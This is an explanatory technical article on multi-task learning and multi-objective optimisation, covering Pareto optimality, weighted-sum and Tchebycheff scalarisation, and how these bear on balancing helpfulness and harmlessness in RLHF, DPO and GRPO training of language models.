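# Multi-task learning and multi-objective optimisation, and how their methods transfer to language model alignment

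## Tasks, objectives and trade-offs in model training

Multi-task learning (MTL) is a branch of machine learning in which one model learns several tasks at once, with some parameters shared between them. Multi-objective optimisation (MOO) is the study of problems with two or more objectives that may conflict. An objective is any quantity that training should increase or decrease. The two fields developed separately but have overlapped a good deal since 2018. Developers of language models now face a problem similar to both, because they train a single model to be helpful, harmless, accurate and brief, and improving one of these qualities can worsen another.

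### From shared representations to a vector of losses

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1993) gave multi-task learning its name, and a longer article with the same main title (Caruana, 1997) supplied much of the early evidence. The approach aims to improve generalisation, meaning performance on data outside the training set. For example, a small neural network that learns only to steer a car from pictures of the road often ignores the lane markings, because they take up little of the image and are not always there. If the network must also locate the centre line, its hidden layer, which holds its internal representation of the picture, has to register the markings. The steering output reads from the same layer, so it can use them too.

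Caruana tested multi-task learning on simulated road images reduced to a single line of 32 pixels. The network learned steering alongside eight extra tasks, such as finding the edges of the road. Its steering error was about 16% lower than that of the best single-task network and 28% lower than the single-task average. A second test used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The main task was to identify patients at low risk of dying, and the extra tasks were to predict lab results that doctors usually get only after admission. Caruana reported that the multi-task network made 5–10% fewer errors, though only three of the five comparisons were statistically significant.

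Caruana tested whether extra outputs would help even if they were unrelated to the main task, by adding noise or using up spare capacity. He shuffled the extra labels among the training cases, which kept the labels' distribution but broke their link to the main task, and the benefit disappeared.

At this stage, extra tasks were added to improve performance on the main task, not to balance performance across tasks. When tasks competed, Caruana usually advised optimising one at a time and letting the others get worse. Extra tasks could also hurt performance. Adding a second error measure to the pneumonia network as another output cut errors by 11% when the network had to select the safest tenth of patients, but raised them by 2% when it had to select the safest half.

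By the time *A Survey on Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Yang, 2017) appeared, the stated goal had become to improve every task, without privileging any of them. It is then unclear which of two parameter settings is better when one does better on task 1 and the other on task 2, a problem that doesn't arise when there is a single main task.

Multi-objective optimisation (MOO) already had a vocabulary for these trade-offs. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the field to operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources, and lists uses in finance, engineering design and transport planning. The optimality conditions behind MOO's gradient methods go back to work by Kuhn and Tucker in 1951, and from about 2000 several groups built descent algorithms on them.

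Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, brought this machinery to deep networks. (Others had combined the two fields before, for instance in kernel learning, but with methods that did not suit large neural networks.) The usual recipe had been to minimise a weighted sum of the task losses. Sener and Koltun instead treated each task's loss as an objective in its own right and wrote the problem with a vector:

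$$\min_{\theta}\ \big(L_1(\theta),\, L_2(\theta),\, \dots,\, L_T(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters and $L_t$ for the loss on task $t$. Treating the losses as a vector changes the goal of training, because there is generally no single solution that minimises every loss. The search is instead for solutions where no alternative is at least as good on every task and better on at least one.

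Sener and Koltun's experiments show tasks both competing and cooperating. In one, a small network read two overlapping handwritten digits, one at the top left and one at the bottom right. Separate networks reached 97.2% and 95.9% accuracy, while a shared network with equally weighted losses reached 96.5% and 95.0%. No fixed weighting that they tried matched the separate networks. In another experiment, a network labelled each pixel in street scenes, told individual objects apart and estimated depth. The best joint model beat the single-task models on all three tasks, but a joint model with equal weights beat them only at telling objects apart and did worse on the other two. Sener and Koltun attribute the difference to their optimiser, MGDA (the multiple-gradient descent algorithm). Researchers still dispute how much credit such optimisers deserve, which a later section discusses.

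### Pareto dominance, optimality and stationarity

Four imaginary language models, scored from 0 to 1 on two objectives with higher being better, are enough to fix the terms.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Model that dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.3 | none |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.7 | none |
| R | 0.5 | 0.6 | Q |
| S | 0.2 | 0.9 | none |

Suppose models P, Q, R and S score (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.7), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9) on helpfulness and harmlessness. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Q dominates R because it scores 0.1 higher on both objectives. In every other pair, each model is better on one objective, so neither dominates. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, so P, Q and S are optimal here. The Pareto front is the set of scores that the optimal models reach, which here are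 the scores of P, Q and S.

Pareto optimality is a weak standard. P has the worst harmlessness score of the four but is still Pareto optimal, because none of the others is as helpful. A model that complied with every request might well be Pareto optimal too. For anyone who cares only about these two scores, the standard gives a reason to reject R, but no reason to prefer any one of P, Q and S over the others.

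It is also relative to the candidates. If someone trained a fifth model that scored (0.7, 0.8), it would dominate Q, and Q would drop off the front. For a real network the candidates are all the settings its parameters could take, and nobody can compare a model with all of those. Gradient methods therefore rely on a local test. Write the objectives as losses $f_1, \dots, f_m$, to be made small (a score turns into a loss with a change of sign). A point $\theta$ is Pareto stationary if there are weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, summing to one, for which

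$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \nabla f_i(\theta) = 0.$$

For example, with a single parameter $\theta$, the losses $f_1 = (\theta - 1)^2$ and $f_2 = (\theta + 1)^2$ are lowest at 1 and −1 respectively. At $\theta = 2$ the slopes are 2 and 6. Both are positive, so no weighted average of them is zero, and a small decrease in $\theta$ lowers both losses. At $\theta = 0.5$ the slopes are −1 and 3. Weights of 3/4 and 1/4 make their average zero, and any small step that lowers one loss raises the other. Some weighted average of the slopes is zero at every point from −1 to 1.

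In this example the stationary points are also the Pareto optimal ones, because both losses are convex (bowl-shaped). Neural network losses are not convex, so for them stationarity is necessary for Pareto optimality but not sufficient, as Sener and Koltun note. A point where one loss is stuck in a poor local minimum is Pareto stationary regardless of the other losses, because all the weight can be put on that loss. A proof that an algorithm reaches a Pareto stationary point therefore does not guarantee that the point is Pareto optimal.

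Choosing among optimal models requires deciding how much each objective matters. This is usually expressed as a preference vector, a list of non-negative weights that sum to one, with one weight for each objective. Chen and colleagues give the example of a customer service application that emphasises harmlessness and safety, while an educational tool might put reasoning and factual accuracy first. For the two objectives above, the customer service developer might choose (0.2, 0.8). The obvious way to train for this preference is to use the same numbers as weights in a sum, which the next section examines. However, many algorithms change their weights during training, and the final weights may be far from those the user chose.

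Methods also differ in what they return, and Chen and colleagues classify the whole field on this basis. Some methods return one balanced model, such as Q. Work on MTL has mostly aimed for this, typically treating every task as equally important. Others return a finite set, such as P, Q and S together, and leave the choice to the user (hypervolume, discussed later, measures the quality of such sets). The most ambitious return a continuous range, a structure from which a user can produce a model for any preference vector on demand, including vectors not used in training. When training even one network takes a lot of compute, methods that return a set or a range need to be more efficient, because a separate full training run for every trade-off soon becomes impractical.

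### How language models are trained after pretraining

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a web page, but it does not reliably follow instructions, since a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Later stages train the model to be helpful and harmless, and most of the trade-offs in the following sections arise in these stages.

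*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. In the second, people rank several responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. In the third, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

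Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the formulas. The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, according to which the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$, given prompt $x$, is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, people are equally likely to prefer either one. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training fits the reward function $r$ to maximise the probability of the choices people actually made.

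The reinforcement learning step treats the language model as a policy $\pi$, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets its strength. There are two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only for text like the text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The best possible policy for this objective has a closed form:

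$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big).$$

If only two responses are possible, equally likely under the reference model and one reward point apart, the best policy gives the better one 73% of the probability when $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.99% when $\beta = 0.1$. So $\beta$ sets the trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference, and ordinary RLHF is already a problem with two objectives, combined in a weighted sum. In the InstructGPT work, RLHF made the model worse at some public language benchmarks, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered much of it by adding a further term to the objective, which mixes in updates that keep the pretraining text probable.

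Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The trick is to turn the closed form around. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

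$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the implied reward gap is 0.14 and the loss falls only to 0.626, so the loss still pushes the policy strongly in the same direction. The KL limit enters the loss through $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ rather than as a separate penalty term.

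Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the reinforcement learning and makes it cheaper. The older standard algorithm, PPO, scales each update by an advantage: how much better a response did than a baseline. It gets the baseline from a second network, often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced that network with a comparison inside a group. The policy writes $G$ responses to the same prompt, each gets a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

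$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token in the response receives this advantage. With four responses and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the response with reward 1 gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If all four have the same reward, every numerator is zero and the reward provides no signal for that prompt.

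Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when the rewards in a group vary little, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the biases of the method. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question. In a group of that size, a right answer gets an advantage of 1 if half the responses are right, and 7.9 if it is the only right one.

GRPO raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on the school-level problems of the GSM8K benchmark, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems of MATH. That work used learned reward models and put the KL penalty directly in the loss, but GRPO requires neither. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with a verifier that awards 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*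 (2026) leaves out the KL penalty. However, GRPO's formula takes only one reward per response.

### Three situations that share a name

Chen and colleagues write multi-task learning, language model alignment and several other problems in the same form, as a vector of objectives over one set of parameters. This is mathematically sound, but it leaves out where the conflict between objectives comes from. In work on language models, people use "multi-objective" for at least three different situations.

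In one kind of multi-task training, each prompt belongs to a single task, so a model learns to write code from some examples and to do mathematics from others. *DeepSeekMath* includes an experiment of this kind during continued pretraining. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained first on code and then on mathematics fell from 25.0% to 12.2% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, during the mathematics stage. Training on a mixture of the two raised the HumanEval score to 29.3%. Compared with training on mathematics alone, the mixture lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, from 20.5% to 17.6% when the model worked in words, but raised it from 11.4% to 19.7% when the model could solve the problem by writing Python.

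Training can also apply several criteria to the same response. For example, if a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, a fuller answer is more useful both to a worried parent and to someone with bad intentions, so it may score higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness. Because the policy gives a single response, training has to trade off the two scores.

In the third situation, several people judge the same criterion differently. Ouyang and colleagues used a team of 40 contractors, and they acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly those labellers and the researchers, and not human values at large. A single reward model cannot distinguish disagreement within such a group from shared uncertainty. If 60% of labellers firmly prefer response A and 40% firmly prefer B, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx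 0.41$. It fits the same gap if every labeller is unsure and chooses A 60% of the time.

The MTL literature has mostly studied different tasks, each with its own labels and loss. Zhang and Yang report that most work is on supervised tasks, and in their general setting the tasks have different training inputs. *Multi-Task Learning Based on Support Vector Machines and Twin Support Vector Machines* (2025) still calls the supervised setting predominant.

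Many well-known multi-task experiments give all tasks the same inputs. Each of Caruana's road images had nine labels, and each of Sener and Koltun's street scenes had three. In most cases, this only superficially resembles judging one response on several criteria, so the results may not carry over directly to alignment.

[Correction to the sentence just above: it should read only "The resemblance is superficial."]

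A depth map and a set of pixel labels are separate outputs, each with its own right answer, and both can be right at once. The tasks conflict only because they share parameters of limited capacity, so a large enough network could in principle do both as well as two separate networks. Sener and Koltun's results on overlapping digits are consistent with this, since they found a shared network that matched the separate networks on both digits.

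A larger network cannot remove a trade-off between two criteria that apply to the same response. If the most helpful answer to a prompt is not the most harmless one, the network still has to give one answer, however well it has learned both criteria. The same is true when people disagree about which answer is best, unless the model can tell who is asking. It can then answer each person differently, and the problem again becomes one of different tasks on different prompts.

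## What a weighted sum of objectives can and cannot reach

Linear scalarisation replaces several objectives with their weighted sum. For task losses $L_1, \dots, L_T$ and non-negative weights that add up to one, training minimises

$$L_w(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t L_t(\theta).$$

If the objectives are rewards, training maximises their weighted sum. This method makes most sense when the objectives can be measured in the same unit. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine where different policies yield different quantities of several minerals. If each mineral sells at a fixed price, the prices can serve as weights and the sum is the revenue. Helpfulness and harmlessness have no market price, so developers usually try several weightings and compare the results. Some trade-offs may be unreachable however many weightings they try.

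### Sampling ratios as weights

A developer can set the weights without ever writing down a weighted sum. Suppose each training example comes from task $t$ with probability $w_t$, and let $\ell_t(x; \theta)$ be the loss on one example $x$ from that task's data $D_t$. The expected loss on the next example is

$$\sum_{t} w_t\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_t}\big[\ell_t(x; \theta)\big] = \sum_{t} w_t L_t(\theta),$$

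which is the same weighted sum. The expected gradients match too, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. So a developer who shuffles 90,000 coding examples together with 10,000 mathematics examples is minimising a weighted sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, perhaps without meaning to. DeepSeek's mixture of code and mathematics was a weighted sum in this sense.

The equivalence holds for the average update, but individual updates can differ considerably. If a task has a weight of 0.01 and the developer samples in proportion to the weights, 72% of batches of 32 examples contain no examples from that task. Sampling the tasks equally and multiplying their losses by suitable factors gives the same average update, but the task then makes a small contribution to almost every batch. Example length also affects the weights. If training averages the loss over tokens and the coding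 examples are four times as long as the mathematics ones, equal numbers of examples give coding a weight of 0.8.

The same method works when several criteria apply to one response. Scoring each response on a single randomly drawn criterion, where criterion $i$ has probability $w_i$, gives the same expected policy gradient as scoring it on the weighted sum of all the criteria, but the gradient estimate is noisier.

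### What positive weights guarantee

If every weight is positive, any solution with the highest possible weighted sum is Pareto optimal. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a solution with scores $v^*$ maximises $\sum_i w_i v_i$, and suppose some other attainable solution, with scores $v$, dominates it. Then $v_i \ge v_i^*$ on every objective and $v_i > v_i^*$ on at least one. Multiplying by positive weights and adding up gives

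$$\sum_i w_i v_i > \sum_i w_i v_i^*,$$

which contradicts the assumption that $v^*$ had the highest sum. Nothing here requires the objectives to be convex.

If some weights are zero, maximising the weighted sum guarantees only a weakly Pareto optimal solution, meaning that no alternative beats it on every objective at once. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, give an example with two actions that score (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). With all the weight on the first objective, the two actions tie, so maximising the sum can select the first action even though the second dominates it.

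The converse would be that every Pareto optimal solution maximises some weighted sum, and this can fail. Consider again the user who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Suppose there are only three possible responses, scored on helpfulness and harmlessness: a full answer A at (1, 0), a refusal B at (0, 1), and a vague warning C at (0.4, 0.4). None of the three dominates another, so all are Pareto optimal. With weight $w$ on helpfulness, the sums are

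$$A: w, \qquad B: 1 - w, \qquad C: 0.4.$$

The larger of $w$ and $1 - w$ is always at least 0.5, so no weights select C. The selected response switches directly from B to A as $w$ passes 0.5.

On a graph of the two scores, the weights fix the slope of a straight line. Maximising the weighted sum means sliding this line outwards to the last attainable point. C lies below the segment that joins A and B, so the line always passes C before reaching at least one of them. If C were at (0.6, 0.6), it would lie above the segment, and any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

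Such dents cannot occur if the set of attainable scores is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. If $v$ is a Pareto optimal point in a convex attainable set, the set does not overlap with the region of points that are better than $v$ on every objective. That region is also convex, and two convex sets that don't overlap can be separated by a flat surface (a line, when there are two objectives). The coefficients of that surface are the weights that select $v$. They cannot be negative, because the region of better points extends without limit in every improving direction, but they can be zero. For example, if the attainable scores fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the point (1, 0) is Pareto optimal, but only the weights (1, 0) select it.

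Losses that are convex functions of the parameters give the same result, but neural network losses aren't convex. Chen and colleagues note that a weighted sum finds only the endpoints of a front that is concave throughout. In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019), Lin, Zhen and colleagues ran 100 random weightings on a synthetic problem with a concave front and could not cover the front.

### Tchebycheff scalarisation and its smooth version

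Tchebycheff scalarisation looks at the objective that is furthest behind instead of adding the objectives up. It takes an ideal point $z$, usually the best value that each objective can reach on its own (sometimes plus a small margin), and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{i}\ w_i\big(z_i - r_i(\theta)\big).$$

With an ideal point of (1, 1) and equal weights, A's weighted shortfall is 0 on helpfulness and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on harmlessness, so its largest is 0.5. B's largest is also 0.5. C's is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on both objectives, which makes C the best of the three by this measure.

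Chen and colleagues state that a solution is weakly Pareto optimal if and only if some preference vector makes it a Tchebycheff optimum. Tchebycheff scalarisation can therefore reach solutions on non-convex parts of the front. If the optimum for a given preference vector is unique, it is also Pareto optimal in the full sense. The weights have a different meaning than in a weighted sum, because under mild conditions all the weighted shortfalls are equal at the optimum. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the shortfall on the first objective is then a quarter of the shortfall on the second.

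*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) writes both the weighted sum and the Tchebycheff function as a p-norm of the shortfalls, with $p = 1$ for the weighted sum and $p = \infty$ for Tchebycheff. A larger $p$ gives more influence to the largest shortfall. With equal weights, C beats A and B once $p$ is above about 1.36, which is fairly close to the weighted sum.

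The drawback is the maximum. Its gradient comes entirely from whichever objective is furthest behind, and it changes abruptly when another one falls behind. The function has no gradient at all where the weighted shortfalls are equal, and the optimum usually lies exactly there. Training tends to zigzag around it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

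$$g_\mu(\theta) = \mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - r_i(\theta))}{\mu}\right).$$

The parameter $\mu$ sets the amount of smoothing. $g_\mu$ is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most $\mu \log m$, which is 0.069 for two objectives and $\mu = 0.1$. If the objectives are convex, getting within $\epsilon$ of the best value takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps with the maximum, but only $1/\epsilon$ with a well-chosen smooth version. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is roughly 10,000 steps compared with 100, ignoring constants.

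Differentiating $g_\mu$ shows what it does during training:

$$\nabla g_\mu = -\sum_i p_i\, w_i \nabla r_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp\big(w_i(z_i - r_i)/\mu\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(w_j(z_j - r_j)/\mu\big)}.$$

Each update is the same as for a weighted sum whose weights depend on the current shortfalls. With equal preference weights and $\mu = 0.1$, harmlessness gets 99.3% of the weight at A, and the two objectives get 50% each at C.

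*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the smooth version approaches the linear weighted sum as $\mu$ grows, so too much smoothing brings back the weighted sum's limitations. With equal weights, C wins in the example only if $\mu$ is below about 0.61. Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a small enough $\mu$ makes every Pareto optimal solution reachable, but they found no single value that worked best across five engineering design problems. In their experiments on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes with three tasks, the plain Tchebycheff model was on average 5.67% worse than separate single-task models, while the smooth one was 8.54% better.

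### Policies that choose at random

There is a good objection to applying any of this to language models. A language model doesn't have to pick one of A, B and C, because it samples its responses. Its average score on objective $i$ for a prompt is

$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r_i(y),$$

which is linear in the probabilities. If one policy averages $J$ and another averages $J'$, a policy that follows the first with probability $\alpha$ and the second otherwise averages $\alpha J + (1 - \alpha) J'$. So every point on the segment between two attainable points is attainable, and the set is convex.

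In the example, choosing between the full answer and the refusal by coin flip gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates C. If average scores are what matters, nothing is lost when the weighted sum does not select C.

Qiu and colleagues show that the average scores of all stochastic policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and that positive weights therefore reach all the Pareto optimal policies and no others. They also show that this can fail if policies must be deterministic. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, find a similar shape for systems that run indefinitely. Its corners are deterministic policies, and neighbouring corners differ in what they do in a single state. For language models, *Panacea* (2024) proves that linear and Tchebycheff scalarisation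 both recover the whole front. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses only weighted sums because they recover the full front when it is convex.

A deterministic model can also get most of the benefit. If it consistently answers one half of a thousand similar prompts in full and refuses the other half, its average across prompts is also (0.5, 0.5).

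However, a weighted sum may not let us select a point that it can reach in principle. With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of the two have a weighted sum of 0.5, so the coin flip ties with both extremes. With any other weights, either A or B alone has the highest sum. Qiu and colleagues point out that a weighted sum gives no control along a flat face like this one, while Tchebycheff scalarisation can pick out each point. In this example, let the policy choose A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, so that the shortfalls from (1, 1) are $1 - p$ and $p$. With weights $w$ and $1 - w$, the weighted shortfalls are equal when $w(1 - p) = (1 - w)p$, which gives $p = w$. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 therefore produce a policy that answers in full 70% of the time. The smooth version keeps this control. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) shows that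 on a polytope, each positive preference vector gives one set of average scores, and every Pareto optimal set of scores has a preference vector that produces it.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, and the penalty removes these ties. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_m$ with weights $w$, training maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_i w_i r_i - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right].$$

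The closed form for a single reward suggests a candidate, with the weighted sum in place of the reward:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i(x, y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z_w(x)$ is the normalising sum, as before. Taking logarithms gives $\sum_i w_i r_i = \beta \log(\pi_w / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z_w$. Substituting this into the objective leaves, for each prompt,

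$$\beta \log Z_w(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_w).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi_w$ is the only optimum.

Suppose A, B and C are equally likely under the reference model and $\beta = 0.1$. With equal weights, the optimal policy gives A and B 42.2% each and C 15.5%. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.51 increases A only to 46.5%, whereas the optimal policy without the penalty would always choose A. At 0.6, A gets 78.7%. The effect of a weight depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, a weight of 0.6 gives A only 37.9%, so changing the penalty after tuning the weights also changes the trade-off.

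The convexity argument still holds with the KL penalty, because the average rewards are linear in the policy and the KL divergence is convex in it. If closeness to the reference policy counts as one more objective, weighted sums therefore still reach every optimal trade-off.

The formula also shows that weighting rewards differs from flipping a coin between specialists. Let $\pi_i$ be the specialist for reward $i$, meaning the optimal policy for that reward alone with the same $\beta$. Because the weights add up to one, $\pi_w$ is proportional to the product of the $\pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}$, which is why some methods can combine separately trained models at decoding time. A product favours responses that are acceptable under every reward. In the example, a coin flip between the helpfulness and harmlessness specialists produces C about 0.25% of the time, against 15.5% for $\pi_w$. But if the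 reference model makes all three responses equally likely, no weights can make C the most likely.

### Limited networks and imperfect training

*Panacea*'s proof assumes that the model can represent any probability distribution over responses. A real model has finitely many parameters, and the policies it can represent may not include every mixture of those policies.

How much this matters probably depends on the source of the conflict. For the question about household chemicals, a network that can write both the full answer and the refusal only has to give their opening words the right probabilities and then continue whichever it started, which is not hard for a language model. But if one policy uses all of the network's capacity for code and the other uses all of it for mathematics, a single network of the same size may lack the capacity for both.

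Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) show in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that limited capacity can make the Pareto front non-convex even in simple networks. They study $k$ regression tasks with the same inputs. A two-layer linear network computes $q$ shared features, and each task's prediction is a weighted combination of those features. If $q$ is at least $k$, the network can do as well as possible on every task at once, so the front is a single point and any positive weights reach it. If $q$ is smaller, the tasks compete for the features.

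Suppose the network has one shared feature, represented by the unit vector $s$, and let the vector $\hat{y}_i$ be the best linear predictions for task $i$. The network's score on task $i$ is then $\langle \hat{y}_i, s \rangle^2$. The inner product is squared because a task can multiply the feature by a negative number, so a feature that points directly away from the target is as useful as one that points towards it. As a result, the attainable scores for $k$ tasks form $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces, one for each pattern of signs (counting a pattern and its reverse as one). The Pareto front can have a valley where these surfaces meet, and a weighted sum can't select a point at the bottom of it.

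For example, suppose three tasks have vectors of length 1 and pairwise inner products of −0.2. The best feature that serves all three equally captures 0.36 of each task, and (0.36, 0.36, 0.36) is Pareto optimal. Another feature scores (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), and by symmetry two others have the 0.8 on the second or third task instead. If the weights sum to 1, at least one task has a weight of a third or more, so the feature that favours that task has a weighted sum of at least 0.4. The balanced solution's weighted sum is always 0.36, so no choice of weights makes it the optimum.

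Hu and colleagues give a test for whether this can happen. For one shared feature, weighted sums reach the whole front if flipping the signs of some of the vectors can leave no two with a negative inner product. Under mild assumptions, they reach it only in that case. Three tasks whose vectors all have negative inner products with each other fail the test, because flipping one vector fixes two pairs and leaves the third negative. If the vectors are random, the chance of passing falls exponentially with the number of tasks. There is a similar test for $k - 1$ features.

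They also tested this on real data, predicting torques for three robot arms with a single shared feature. The solutions from 100,000 random weightings clustered around the corners and edges of the front, where one or two of the tasks do well, and left most of the centre empty. Two versions of MGDA reached the centre, but this result does not show how such optimisers compare with weighted sums on larger networks.

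The proof covers two-layer linear networks with squared loss, inputs shared by all tasks, and either 1 or $k - 1$ hidden features. Hu and colleagues expect the widths in between to behave similarly but have not proved it, and they say it is unclear whether their techniques extend to non-linear networks. The result shows that a front can be non-convex when tasks compete for capacity. Because these networks are very different from a transformer that samples text, it does not establish that weighted sums miss balanced language models.

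They again propose randomising. If we keep several networks and choose one at random for each input, the achievable average losses form a convex set. In the three-task case, choosing among the three lopsided features with equal probability gives an average of (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), which dominates the balanced solution. A language model developer could do the same by sending each request to one of two models at random, but would have to store both. If the conflict is between code and mathematics, sending each prompt to the model that handles it well would be better still.

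Representing the best policy is not enough if training can't find it. The convexity argument is about probabilities, but training adjusts parameters, and there it can stall. For a policy that gives each response its own adjustable score (a logit, which a softmax turns into a probability), the gradient of the average reward with respect to the score of response $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(R(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\big), \qquad R(y) = \sum_i w_i r_i(y).$$

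Suppose the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so that always choosing B is best, but the policy currently chooses A 99.9% of the time and B otherwise. The gradient for B is then 0.0002, compared with 0.05 if the two were equally likely. Sampling makes this worse because a GRPO group of 64 responses includes B only about 6% of the time, and a group containing only A provides no signal. A run that stops after a fixed budget can easily end far from the optimum for its weights, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the trade-off was unreachable.

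### Average scores and single responses

The most serious problem with the objection is that each user sees a single response, not an average. Someone who asks about household chemicals once gets either the full answer or the refusal, and neither scores (0.5, 0.5), which is the coin flip's average.

Let $u$ be a function that turns several scores into one measure of how good an outcome is. A developer can apply $u$ to the average scores to get the utility of expected rewards, $u(\mathbb{E}[r])$, or apply it to each response's scores and then average to get the expected utility, $\mathbb{E}[u(r)]$. The two are equal if $u$ is a weighted sum, but differ for most other functions. The table below uses equal weights. Its Tchebycheff columns measure the shortfall from an ideal point of (1, 1), so smaller values are better.

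| Policy | Average scores | Weighted sum | Tchebycheff shortfall of the averages | Average Tchebycheff shortfall per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Coin flip between A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

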